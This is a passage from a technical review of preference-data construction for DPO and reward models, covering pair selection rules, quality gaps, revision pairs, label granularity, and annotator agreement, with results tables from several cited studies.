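The usual rule takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. In *BEACON* (2025), for example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writes 16 responses per prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the top and bottom ones. The researchers skip a prompt if all 16 scores are the same. Some developers also set a minimum for the top score and for the gap between the two scores, and these limits can vary by topic. For safety prompts, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* requires a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1, which are looser limits than it sets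 for helpfulness.

One reason to pair the best response with the worst is that scoring errors are least likely to reverse their order. If scores follow a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations (SD) on average. The best and worst differ by an average of 2.3 SD in a set of five, 3.5 SD in a set of 16 and 5.5 SD in a set of 200. Larger sets also contain a better top response, so we would expect training to improve with the number of samples.

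### Two standard deviations below the mean

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that sampling more responses per prompt often doesn't improve results when the best response is paired with the worst. They trained four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on the models' own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. With best-against-worst pairs, the instruction-tuned Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other models' results fluctuated or eventually declined.

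To find better pairs, the researchers drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean and SD of their rewards. They then picked seven responses: those with the highest and lowest rewards, and those closest to the mean and to 1 and 2 SD above and below it. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairs and trained each of the four models on every dataset. Pairing the response near 2 SD above the mean with the one near 2 SD below it worked best in most cases. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, this pairing reached 48.2%, about 3 points more than pairing the best and worst of five samples.

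They repeated part of the experiment on that model with 400 samples per prompt:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest reward | Chosen: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1 SD below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 1 SD above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| 2 SD above | 28.4 | n/a |

The table is strong evidence against rejecting the lowest response, but weak evidence for rejecting one exactly 2 SD below the mean. When the highest response is chosen, rejecting an average response works almost as well as rejecting one 2 SD below average, and differences of about a point could be chance. In a separate test, the researchers rejected the responses closest to 3 and 4 SD below the mean and got 44.1% and 43.6%, compared with 43.1% for the lowest. In a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 samples is on average 2.7 SD below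 the mean, so all three rules usually select the same response.

Best-against-worst pairs also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. They argue that the gap between the best and worst rewards grows with the number of samples until the loss is nearly flat and the model learns little more. But DPO's loss doesn't use the reward model's scores. It flattens when the implicit reward gap is large, which can happen quickly if the rejected response is easy to recognize as bad. The worst of 400 samples may be off topic or cut short, and the model learns little from avoiding a mistake it makes once in 400 attempts. Zhao and colleagues offered a similar explanation for their weak results with the worst of eight.

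The highest score in a large set of responses may be an error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a wrong answer to a mathematics question that a reward model placed in the 99.8th percentile. The answer was long and had many steps, like a good answer, but never reached the correct result. Such errors could explain why choosing a response that scored 2 SD above the mean sometimes worked better than choosing the highest-scoring one.

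Xiao and colleagues' final recipe uses the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all n samples as the chosen one. As n rose from 5 to 200, results improved steadily for every model except the instruction-tuned Llama, whose results declined slightly after n = 100. The researchers describe the worst of five as a stand-in for 2 SD below the mean, but in a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 SD below. The recipe probably still works because the rejected response's exact position matters little as long as it is not extreme.

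The gain is modest for the number of samples required. Pairing the highest-scoring of 400 samples with one 2 SD below the mean gave 49.1%, while Meng, Xia and Chen had already reported 48.2% on the same model for DPO using the best and worst of five samples. The method mainly helps by avoiding the decline that otherwise comes with larger sample sets.

### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the chosen response matters much more than the rejected one. Their theory starts from how often each response appears on either side. Let w(y) be the share of chosen responses that are y, and l(y) the share of rejected responses that are y. If the two sides are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

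π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × [w(y) / l(y)]^(1/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Apart from a constant, the implicit reward of a response is therefore log [w(y) / l(y)]. A middle response that is chosen as often as it is rejected gets a value of zero. If it never appears in a pair, the formula gives it no value at all, and Pan and colleagues prove that DPO then leaves its probability unchanged. Their proof treats every response separately, though, while a real language model's responses all share the same parameters.

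They draw two conclusions from the formula. First, bad responses that are rarely chosen have a low ratio whether they are rejected often or very often, so making the rejected responses worse should change little. Second, the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to π(y) = w(y), and the model learns to reproduce the chosen responses.

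The second conclusion depends on β. Suppose the reference policy gives good and poor responses equally often, and 60% of the chosen responses are good. With β at 1, the trained model gives good responses 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the formula raises the good-to-poor ratio of 1.5 to the tenth power, and the model gives good responses 98% of the time. Under the formula, then, a model can become much better than its chosen responses.

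For their main experiment, Pan and colleagues collected five responses per prompt from several sources, ranked them with a reward model and trained Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had so far only learned by imitation. It scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.8 on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, before training. These are the results on UltraFeedback, averaged over three runs:

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
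|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Third | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | Second | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Second | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Third | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Changing the rejected response moved the AlpacaEval score by 2.9 points, and changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7. The mathematics scores barely changed either way.

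A better chosen response also widens the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. Raising the average reward of the chosen responses by 2 to 3 points while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval. Keeping the same chosen responses and widening the average gap from 1.3 to 4.5 added only 0.8 points, and widening it from 1.9 to 3.5 in a better set added 1.4.

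### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies mostly cover different ranges of rejected responses. Pan and colleagues' worst response is the lowest of five, while the one that hurt Xiao and colleagues' models was the lowest of 200 or 400. Xiao and colleagues also found that when the highest-scoring response was chosen, it made little difference which response was rejected, as long as its score was between the mean and 2 SD below the mean. Both studies found that raising the quality of the chosen response improves results. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Khaki and colleagues, in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

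The two studies' results differ more when the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one. Pan and colleagues lost only 2.9 points when they used the second-best response as the rejected one, while Xiao and colleagues lost 20 when they used a response 2 SD above the mean. The second-best of five responses from different sources may still be clearly worse than the best, but two responses near the top of 400 samples from one model can be almost equally good. The training loss on those near-equal pairs hardly fell.

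In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that better chosen responses helped only until they were about as good as the trained model's own. They too trained Tülu 3 8B, using pairs in which a larger Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a smaller one wrote the rejected response. Seven model sizes gave 21 combinations, which let them compare wide and narrow quality gaps, as the Olmo 3 experiment did not. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off.

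The chosen responses could even be weaker than the model's own. In a small test, Geng and colleagues trained a Llama model to prefer responses with three bold headings to responses with two. The model averaged 5.9 headings before training, 4.4 after learning to imitate the three-heading responses, and 81.1 after DPO. In the main experiment, training a model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's responses to a 1.5-billion-parameter model's raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 data, which has better chosen responses, gave 63.0.

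This conflicts with Pan and colleagues' idea of a ceiling but may be consistent with their data. The lower-ranked responses in that data could be worse than what Tülu already writes, and Geng and colleagues also saw smaller gains when the chosen responses were much worse than the model's own. The benchmarks also differ. Pan and colleagues found large differences mainly on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers, while most of Geng and colleagues' benchmarks have answers that a program can check.

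*AIR*, which used the same starting model, also found that chosen quality matters, but that wide gaps made results worse. With responses scored from 0 to 9, training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave results 1.3 points higher on average than a gap of 1, and 5.4 points higher than a gap of 4 or more. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. The gap comparison used the same number of pairs in each group but apparently didn't match their chosen scores, so Pan and colleagues' test with identical chosen responses is better evidence on the effect of the gap alone.

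### Pairs that differ in few respects

Two responses that differ in quality can also differ in other ways. The better one may be more accurate but also longer, friendlier and full of lists, and DPO can lower its loss by learning any of these differences. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes pairs that differ as little as possible. In its method, contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), the model being trained writes a response and a stronger model makes small improvements to it. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.

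The paper compares four datasets for Llama 3 8B, all built from the same 32,000 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and reviser. The table shows the average change in accuracy over 18 saved versions of each model on two editions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero, the paper's alternative to DPO, separately raises the chosen response's implicit reward and lowers the rejected one's, whereas DPO trains only on the gap between them.

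| Pairs | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over original | −1.7 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Better of the model's own two responses | +0.6 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Better of two other models' responses | −0.7 | +2.9 | −2.0 | +1.3 |
| Stronger model's new response over the model's own | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |

The last row is the most informative control. Its chosen responses also come from GPT-4 Turbo, but they are new answers instead of revisions, and training on them made the model worse. *AIR* reports a similar result. When every chosen response came from other models and every rejected one from the model being trained, the average score was 15.9, compared with 29.4 when the chosen and rejected responses each came from both sources. In both of the weaker setups, the model could tell chosen from rejected responses by style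 alone.

The advantage of revisions over ordinary judged pairs depends on the loss. With APO-zero, the revisions were clearly better, and the best saved version of the model gained 7.65 points. With plain DPO, they did worse than the model's own judged pairs on the June questions and about the same on the August ones. The revisions were also less minimal than their name suggests. A response and its revision shared only 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 39% for two responses from the same model, and turning one into the other took about 1,100 single-character edits.

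### Dropping pairs with small gaps

Other researchers recommend removing close pairs, as Meta did with human judgments for Llama 3. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, first train a trial model on the whole dataset. They remove a pair if the original model favours the rejected response and the trial model favours it even more, which suggests a wrong label. They then discard many of the pairs to which the trial model still gives a small gap. (The published formula does the opposite and keeps the small gaps, but this is probably a sign error.)

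On Anthropic's human preference data, removing about 6% of pairs raised the win rates of four small models by 2 to 4 points. The gain fell to about 1 point on average when each training batch already contained a wide range of gaps. For one of the models, removing 10% worked best, and the researchers suggest that removing more discarded informative pairs. For image generation, *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) compared the six possible pairs from four images per prompt. Training on the pair with the widest gap worked best, training on the pair with the narrowest gap worked worst, and training on all six fell in between.

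*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) seems to point the other way, since it prefers pairs with small gaps and reports better results than selection by wide ones. But "gap" has two meanings here. A small gap in a judge's scores means that the label may be wrong. A small implicit reward gap means that the model has not yet learned to separate the responses. If the label is reliable, such a pair has more to teach than one that the model already orders correctly. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) combines the two by picking the pair with the largest value of

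σ(−d) × (quality of chosen − quality of rejected),

where d estimates how strongly the model already favours the chosen response. A quality gap of 8 that the model already separates by d = 3 scores 0.38. A quality gap of 3 that it doesn't separate at all scores 1.5 and wins.

Suppose two explanations of why the sky is blue are identical except that one ends "air scatters blue light more than red" and the other ends "air scatters red light more than blue". The text before the first different word has the same probability in both, so it cancels in the implicit reward gap, and training acts only on the claim that makes one response wrong. This makes training unusually precise when the label is correct, but if the labels are reversed, it teaches the false claim just as precisely.

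Scores alone can't reliably separate these cases, because a single label on a pair as close as A and A′ is little better than chance. A close pair is worth keeping when something other than a single score confirms the order, such as a checked answer or repeated measurements. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) uses repeated measurements to train a model that picks strategies for making web pages prominent in AI-written answers. The chosen response is the best-performing combination of strategies, and the rejected response is the most similar combination that a statistical test shows to be worse.

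### Eight responses and the pairs they produce

Suppose a model answers the child's question eight times, and a judge scores the answers, in order, 6, 8, 4, 7, 5, 9, 1 and 6. The answer that scored 1 breaks off after a few words. The last answer, which scored 6, is nearly identical to the one that scored 9 but has one false sentence.

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Middle responses |
|---|---|---|---|
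| Best against worst | 9 | 1 | Unused |
| Nearest to 2 SD above and below the mean | 9 | 1 | Unused |
| Best of eight against worst of the first five | 9 | 4 | 5 to 8 unused |
| Best against a random other | 9 | Any other | One is rejected six times in seven |
| Chosen at least 8, gap of 2 or 3 | 9 or 8 | 7, 6 or 5 | One is rejected |
| Most similar response that is reliably worse | 9 | The last 6 | One is rejected |
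| Revision of the first response | A new, edited version | The first 6 | One is rejected |
| Every pair with a gap of at least 2 | 20 pairs | 20 pairs | Each 6 wins twice and loses twice |

The first two rules pick the same pair because the mean is 5.75 and the SD is 2.33, which puts the point 2 SD below the mean at 1.1. In a set this small, the response nearest that point is nearly always the worst one, so Xiao and colleagues' finding matters only with many more samples.

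Every rule that picks a single pair either ignores the middle responses or uses one as the rejected response. In the second case, DPO initially pushes a decent answer down as hard as it would push down the broken one. Whether this does harm depends on what the model usually writes. Learning to avoid an answer that scores 6 is useful for a model that typically scores 8, but it teaches a model that typically scores 4 to avoid something better than its usual answer. Geng and colleagues suggest that this explains their only two failures, in which they paired responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with responses from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both responses in each pair were much better than Tülu's own, training made both less probable, and Tülu ended up worse than when it started.

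## Whether finer labels reduce noise

A rule that rejects a response scored 6 and keeps one scored 7 works only if the scores are reliable. The same is true of margins, soft labels and learned thresholds. A finer scale could reduce noise, because annotators no longer have to pick a winner between two responses that seem almost equal, but it could also add noise if people don't use five or six levels consistently. There is a proof that finer labels help, but it relies on an assumption about annotators that the human evidence only partly supports.

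### The argument for finer labels

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu et al.) treats every label as an estimate of the share of people who prefer the first response. A label of 1 means the first response is better, 0 means the second is better, and 0.5 means a tie. On a five-level scale, "slightly better" is 0.75 and "slightly worse" is 0.25.

They assume only that labels are unbiased on any scale. If 80% of the population would prefer the first response, the average label must be 0.8, whether annotators have two levels or five. Reward modelling already assumes this for two levels, treating each annotator as a random draw from the population. The new assumption is that adding levels doesn't change the average.

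The soft-label loss is −Z log σ(d) − (1 − Z) log σ(−d), where Z is the label and d is the reward gap. The loss is linear in Z, so its expected value at a given reward gap depends only on the average label. Two unbiased scales therefore have the same expected loss at every reward gap, and with unlimited data they would train the same reward model.

With limited data, the spread of the labels matters too. When the true share is 0.8, a forced choice gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If annotators may also call a tie, they could give 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06.

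Flipping a coin for each tie turns the second set of labels into the first. Half of the ties become wins and half become losses, which gives 80% wins and 20% losses. The coin flips add 0.10 to the variance but no information. Liu and colleagues use this idea to prove that any unbiased scale is at least as good as a forced choice by one standard measure, Rademacher complexity. Rademacher complexity describes how easily a family of models can fit random noise, and it limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The same proof covers DPO.

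Finer labels reduce noise most for pairs whose responses are close in quality. The next table gives the variance of a single label for the explanations of why the sky is blue, assuming annotators use only the levels just above and below the true share.

| Pair | True share | Two levels | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ (nearly equal) | 0.52 | 0.249 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| A and B | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.062 | 0.004 |
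| A and C | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.016 |

This is the best case, because unbiased annotators need not use the nearest levels. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that five levels give lower variance than three. If annotators labelled the pair with a share of 0.8 as either 0.25 or 1, their labels could still average 0.8, but the variance would be 0.11, almost twice the 0.06 from three levels.

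### The granularity experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the argument by reusing the two small reward models from their experiment on the proportion of ties, along with the larger model that simulated the labels. This time they turned the larger model's estimate of each pair's share into labels at four levels of detail. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the trained models ordered correctly, averaged over five runs.

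| Labels | Llama, familiar data | Llama, new data | Gemma, familiar data | Gemma, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact estimate | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On familiar data, finer labels changed the results by about as much as results vary between runs. On new data, they clearly helped, and adding a single middle level produced about two thirds or more of the gain. The new data came from RewardBench, where the larger model ranked first at the time. The gain may have appeared there because finer labels copy that model's judgments more closely.

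The experiment can't test the main assumption, because the researchers generated labels that satisfied it. The simulated annotators also used only the levels nearest the true share. At a share of 0.8, they chose the less popular response 20% of the time with two levels and never with three. This assumes that everyone who would have chosen the less popular response would call a tie if they could. Some would, especially if they had been guessing, but annotators who really prefer that response would still choose it. If everyone who chose it with two levels also chose it with three, the labels would be 1 and 0 in the same proportions, with the same variance of 0.16.

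### What "slightly better" has to mean

Under most annotation guidelines, annotators rate how strongly they prefer one response over the other, so the average label need not match the share of annotators who prefer that response. In the next table, annotators use "better" for strong preferences and "slightly better" for weak ones.

| Opinions | Share preferring A | Average forced choice | Average five-level label |
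|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone slightly prefers A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 80% slightly prefer A, 20% strongly prefer B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 60% slightly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 60% strongly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The five-level label matches the share only in the last row, where nobody uses the finer levels. In the third row, it puts B ahead although most people prefer A. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the average converges to the wrong share. A developer who wants to measure strength of preference might not consider this an error, but the proof doesn't apply to that goal because it assumes the target is the share.

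Liu and colleagues' proposed guideline removes the mismatch by defining "slightly better" as a 75% share. To support the claim that labels are unbiased, they cite Francis Galton's account of a competition to guess an ox's weight, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The comparison fits the new guideline better than ordinary annotation, because Galton's contestants were all estimating the same quantity. Annotators estimating a share would be doing the same, but annotators usually report their own preferences. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that annotators share. If they overestimate how many people like long answers, their average will be too high for every long answer. Liu and colleagues did not test the guideline on people.

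A developer can count votes instead of asking annotators to guess. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels this way, from datasets with several annotations per comparison. At a share of 0.8, the average of three independent forced choices has a variance of 0.053, slightly below the 0.06 for one ideal three-level label. Collecting votes costs more, but it lets the developer estimate the share without assuming what "slightly better" means.

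### Comparing and scoring

The proof also assumes that a coarse label is a fine label with some detail removed. If so, asking for the finer label can't hurt, because the developer can always discard the detail. The same reasoning suggests that scores contain comparisons, since anyone who gives A a 5 and B a 3 has also ranked A above B. Information theory formalizes this as the data-processing inequality, under which processing data can't add information about what the data measure.

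In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether finer labels reduce noise, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give every item a number or to pick the higher item in each pair. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

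| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, from scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
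| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors and took less time than numerical scores in every task. Some of the time saved may come from giving one answer per pair instead of two numbers. For distances between cities, the scores were barely better than guessing when converted into comparisons.

The data-processing inequality applies only to data already collected, and a direct comparison is a new observation. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two items by scoring each one and comparing the scores. A person's standards can also drift from one item to the next. If A is better but the annotator becomes stricter after scoring B, A's score falls and the difference between the two shrinks or reverses. When the annotator sees both together, the same standard applies to each, so its effect on the comparison mostly cancels out.

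Comparisons do not always give better estimates than scores, because a score also contains information about magnitude. Shah and colleagues estimated the true values in three tasks with known answers, using either five people's scores or five people's comparisons. Comparisons gave a much smaller squared error for city distances (0.168 against 0.330), but about the same error for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350), where direct comparisons were nearly as error-prone as scores. Comparisons gave the more accurate ranking in all three tasks. The researchers recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

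Rating taglines, the task most like judging a language model's responses, had the smallest difference in errors, 29% against 31%. Taglines have no correct rating, so "error" in this task means disagreement between participants.

Comparing responses can add noise when people judge a quality as either present or absent. In a pilot study for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), annotators struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. Forcing them to choose lowered their agreement, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no question about each reply.

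A strength scale falls between these formats, since annotators see both responses but also have to judge how much better one is. Shah and colleagues' results show that changing the question can change the judgment, so a developer can't assume that dropping the strength from a graded comparison leaves the same winner as a forced choice. The results don't show that a strength scale is worse than a forced choice.

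### When ratings contradict comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both formats for language model responses. One group of 13 people rated each response separately from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the same responses in pairs, with the option of calling them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format. They report that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of 500 pairs, which breaks down as follows:

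| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or equal in both formats | 40.6% |
| Equal in ratings, a winner in comparisons | 27.5% |
| A winner in ratings, equal in comparisons | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement is about whether the responses were equal. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response about two thirds of the time, which is still weak agreement. If the two formats were unrelated but each had the same proportions of wins and ties, they would match on 33% of pairs by chance.

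The ratings and comparisons came from different people, so not all of the disagreement is due to the format. Bansal and colleagues also found that a fourth person's comparison matched the combined judgment of the first three 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table match 63.1% of the time. Changing the format thus seems to have added little disagreement beyond what existed among people using the same format. It may still have had some effect, since two combined judgments should match more often than one person matches a group.

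The choice between rating and comparing responses probably affected some judgments. In one example, annotators who compared two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. It is easier to separate the effect of the format from differences between annotators with a language model, because the same model can both rate and compare. GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons agreed on 42% of pairs, and GPT-4's agreed on about 50% in a smaller test.

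In Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2-Preference, the same annotators rated two responses from 1 to 5 and then compared them. The combined preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. People who have just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 are likely to make their comparison match those ratings, so this figure probably overstates how well separate ratings predict comparisons. The team also found in early experiments that Bradley-Terry reward models performed relatively poorly when trained on pairs derived from ratings.

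The format people use to evaluate responses also affects which trained model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results with a reference model's answers, the win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. The advantage of training on comparisons disappeared when people rated the responses instead, with gains of 5.0 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 points for the one trained on comparisons.

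### How well annotators agree on strength

Nvidia measures agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For the raw labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. It rose to 0.843 after Nvidia kept only the three closest labels for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs with a spread above two points. Also removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, also after filtering.

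The raw figure of 0.489 is a better guide to how well people agree than the filtered figures, which contain very little information about the annotators. If three people labelled every pair at random on the same six levels, removing pairs with a spread above two would leave a kappa of 0.83, and also removing those that average to zero would raise it to 0.86. With three annotators, the spread filter would remove 72% of the randomly labelled pairs, compared with 10% of the real ones. With five, it couldn't remove any pair, because at least three people always favour the same response, and their labels differ by at most two points.

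*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports lower raw figures of 0.389 for HelpSteer2, whose preferences it derives from rating differences, and 0.268 for MultiPref. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, each labelled by two experts and two crowdworkers, and about 26% of the labels are ties. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the scales differ and the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators couldn't label a pair as a tie.

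Errors should be most common among slight preferences, and several results suggest that they are. Llama 2's reward model was far less accurate on "slightly better" pairs than on "significantly better" ones. Bansal and colleagues found that pairs with conflicting judgments had closer ratings than pairs with consistent ones. In HelpSteer2-Preference, "slightly better" labels accounted for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point lean towards the second response. If the order in which people saw the responses caused this lean, it mostly changed judgments that were already close.

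In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) hid one annotator's label for each HelpSteer3 pair and, where the other annotators agreed on a winner, checked whether the hidden label favoured the same response. It did so 96.35% of the time when the others' preference was slight and 100% of the time when it was stronger. But the released labels had apparently already passed Nvidia's filter, which would make the 100% unavoidable. If one of the other two labels was "better" or "much better", a hidden label for the opposite response would differ from it by at least three points, and the filter would have removed the hidden label or the whole pair. Disagreement could survive only when both of the others had said "slightly better". Khorasani and colleagues also caution that the test doesn't show that strength labels work as probabilities.

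A proper test of whether "slightly better" corresponds to a share near 75% would need many unfiltered labels per pair. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) may offer suitable data. It has 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, and multiple annotators' strong or weak preferences between pairs of responses. A researcher could check whether annotators split more evenly on pairs where most preferences are weak.

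Some disagreement comes from pairs that are not close. *Diverging Preferences* finds that annotators chose different winners on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences. On each pair in that 24%, at least one annotator saw a significant difference and another preferred the other response, so a finer scale would not have turned the conflict into a tie.

### Which errors averaging and thresholds can remove

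Annotators make random errors when they get tired, misread a response or waver between two levels. Averaging removes these errors. Afsharrad and colleagues point out that a graded scale can also make each error smaller, because an error in a binary label always reverses it. On a five-level scale, a slip from "better" to "slightly better" changes the label by 0.25 instead of 1.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for variation caused by inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines. It treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal. Averaging labels cancels random mistakes, but when people want different things, the average measures how they are divided.

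Annotators may also use the scale differently. Suppose the reward gap between two responses is 1.5, and one annotator calls this "better" while a more cautious one calls it "slightly better". If a developer assigns annotators to pairs at random, this difference averages out over many pairs. It doesn't average out if each group of annotators labels its own kind of prompt. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, annotators from a separate company labeled the multilingual part. *ResponseRank* groups comparisons by annotator, which avoids treating one person's "slightly better" as equal to another's.

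Learned thresholds can correct for unevenly spaced rating levels if all annotators use the levels in the same way. If annotators call almost any visible difference "better", the model learns a low threshold for that label. But one shared set of thresholds can't fit both annotators who readily choose strong labels and those who are more cautious, so the model treats the difference between them as random error. Separate thresholds for each company would help only if both companies labeled some of the same pairs. Otherwise, the model can't distinguish milder annotators from smaller differences between responses.

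The amount of random error may also vary by prompt. Khorasani and colleagues train a small network to estimate a scale q for each prompt and use the loss −log σ((d − m) / q), where d is the implicit reward gap and m is a margin based on the strength label. When d is 1 and m is 2, raising q from 1 to 2 reduces the size of the gradient with respect to d from 0.73 to 0.31, which weakens the push to widen the gap. On 800 test prompts, a reward model rated responses from the model trained with learned scales higher than those from the model trained with a constant scale 57.7% of the time. Because q can also reflect errors by the models used to estimate it, the researchers don't claim that it measures annotators' noise.

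In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical content more than once on a 100-point scale. In one dataset, 19.9% of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A coarser scale would hide many of the smaller differences without making the judgments more stable.

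In a second dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. The scale itself may partly explain this, since someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators' errors may not average out, but they leave open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model.

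Neither averaging nor thresholds can remove a bias that all annotators share. Language-model judges have such biases too. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that adding an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as a more assertive tone, reversed 35% of a judge's pairwise preferences but 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. This result favours scoring, but the test also gives scores an advantage, because a judge that gives both responses the same score can't reverse its preference. Developers can randomize the order of responses to turn order bias into random error, which averaging can remove. There is no equally simple fix when every annotator favours a confident tone.

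## What forced choices cannot show about people's values

Collecting more forced choices gives a developer a more precise estimate of the preference share, but it doesn't show whether people who disagree would still disagree if asked again later, which groups they form, or whether a gain on one prompt is worth a loss on another. To find out, the developer has to ask annotators a different kind of question.

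### Three ways to get an even vote

Suppose annotators compare two correct explanations of why the sky is blue, a short one and a detailed one, and split 50–50. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would produce this vote:

- Every annotator answers at random, choosing one explanation today and perhaps the other tomorrow.
- Half the annotators always prefer the short explanation, and half always prefer the detailed one.
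- Nobody has a preference, but the interface has no tie button, so everyone guesses.

If people's answers vary at random, a developer should average them. If groups of people consistently disagree, the developer has a reason to give different users different responses. If nobody has a preference, the developer should ask a better question or leave the pair out.

To separate the cases, Saravanan and colleagues score each answer as 1 for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 for no preference. An annotator's lean is the average score they would give if they could answer the same question many times. Three quantities then describe the population:

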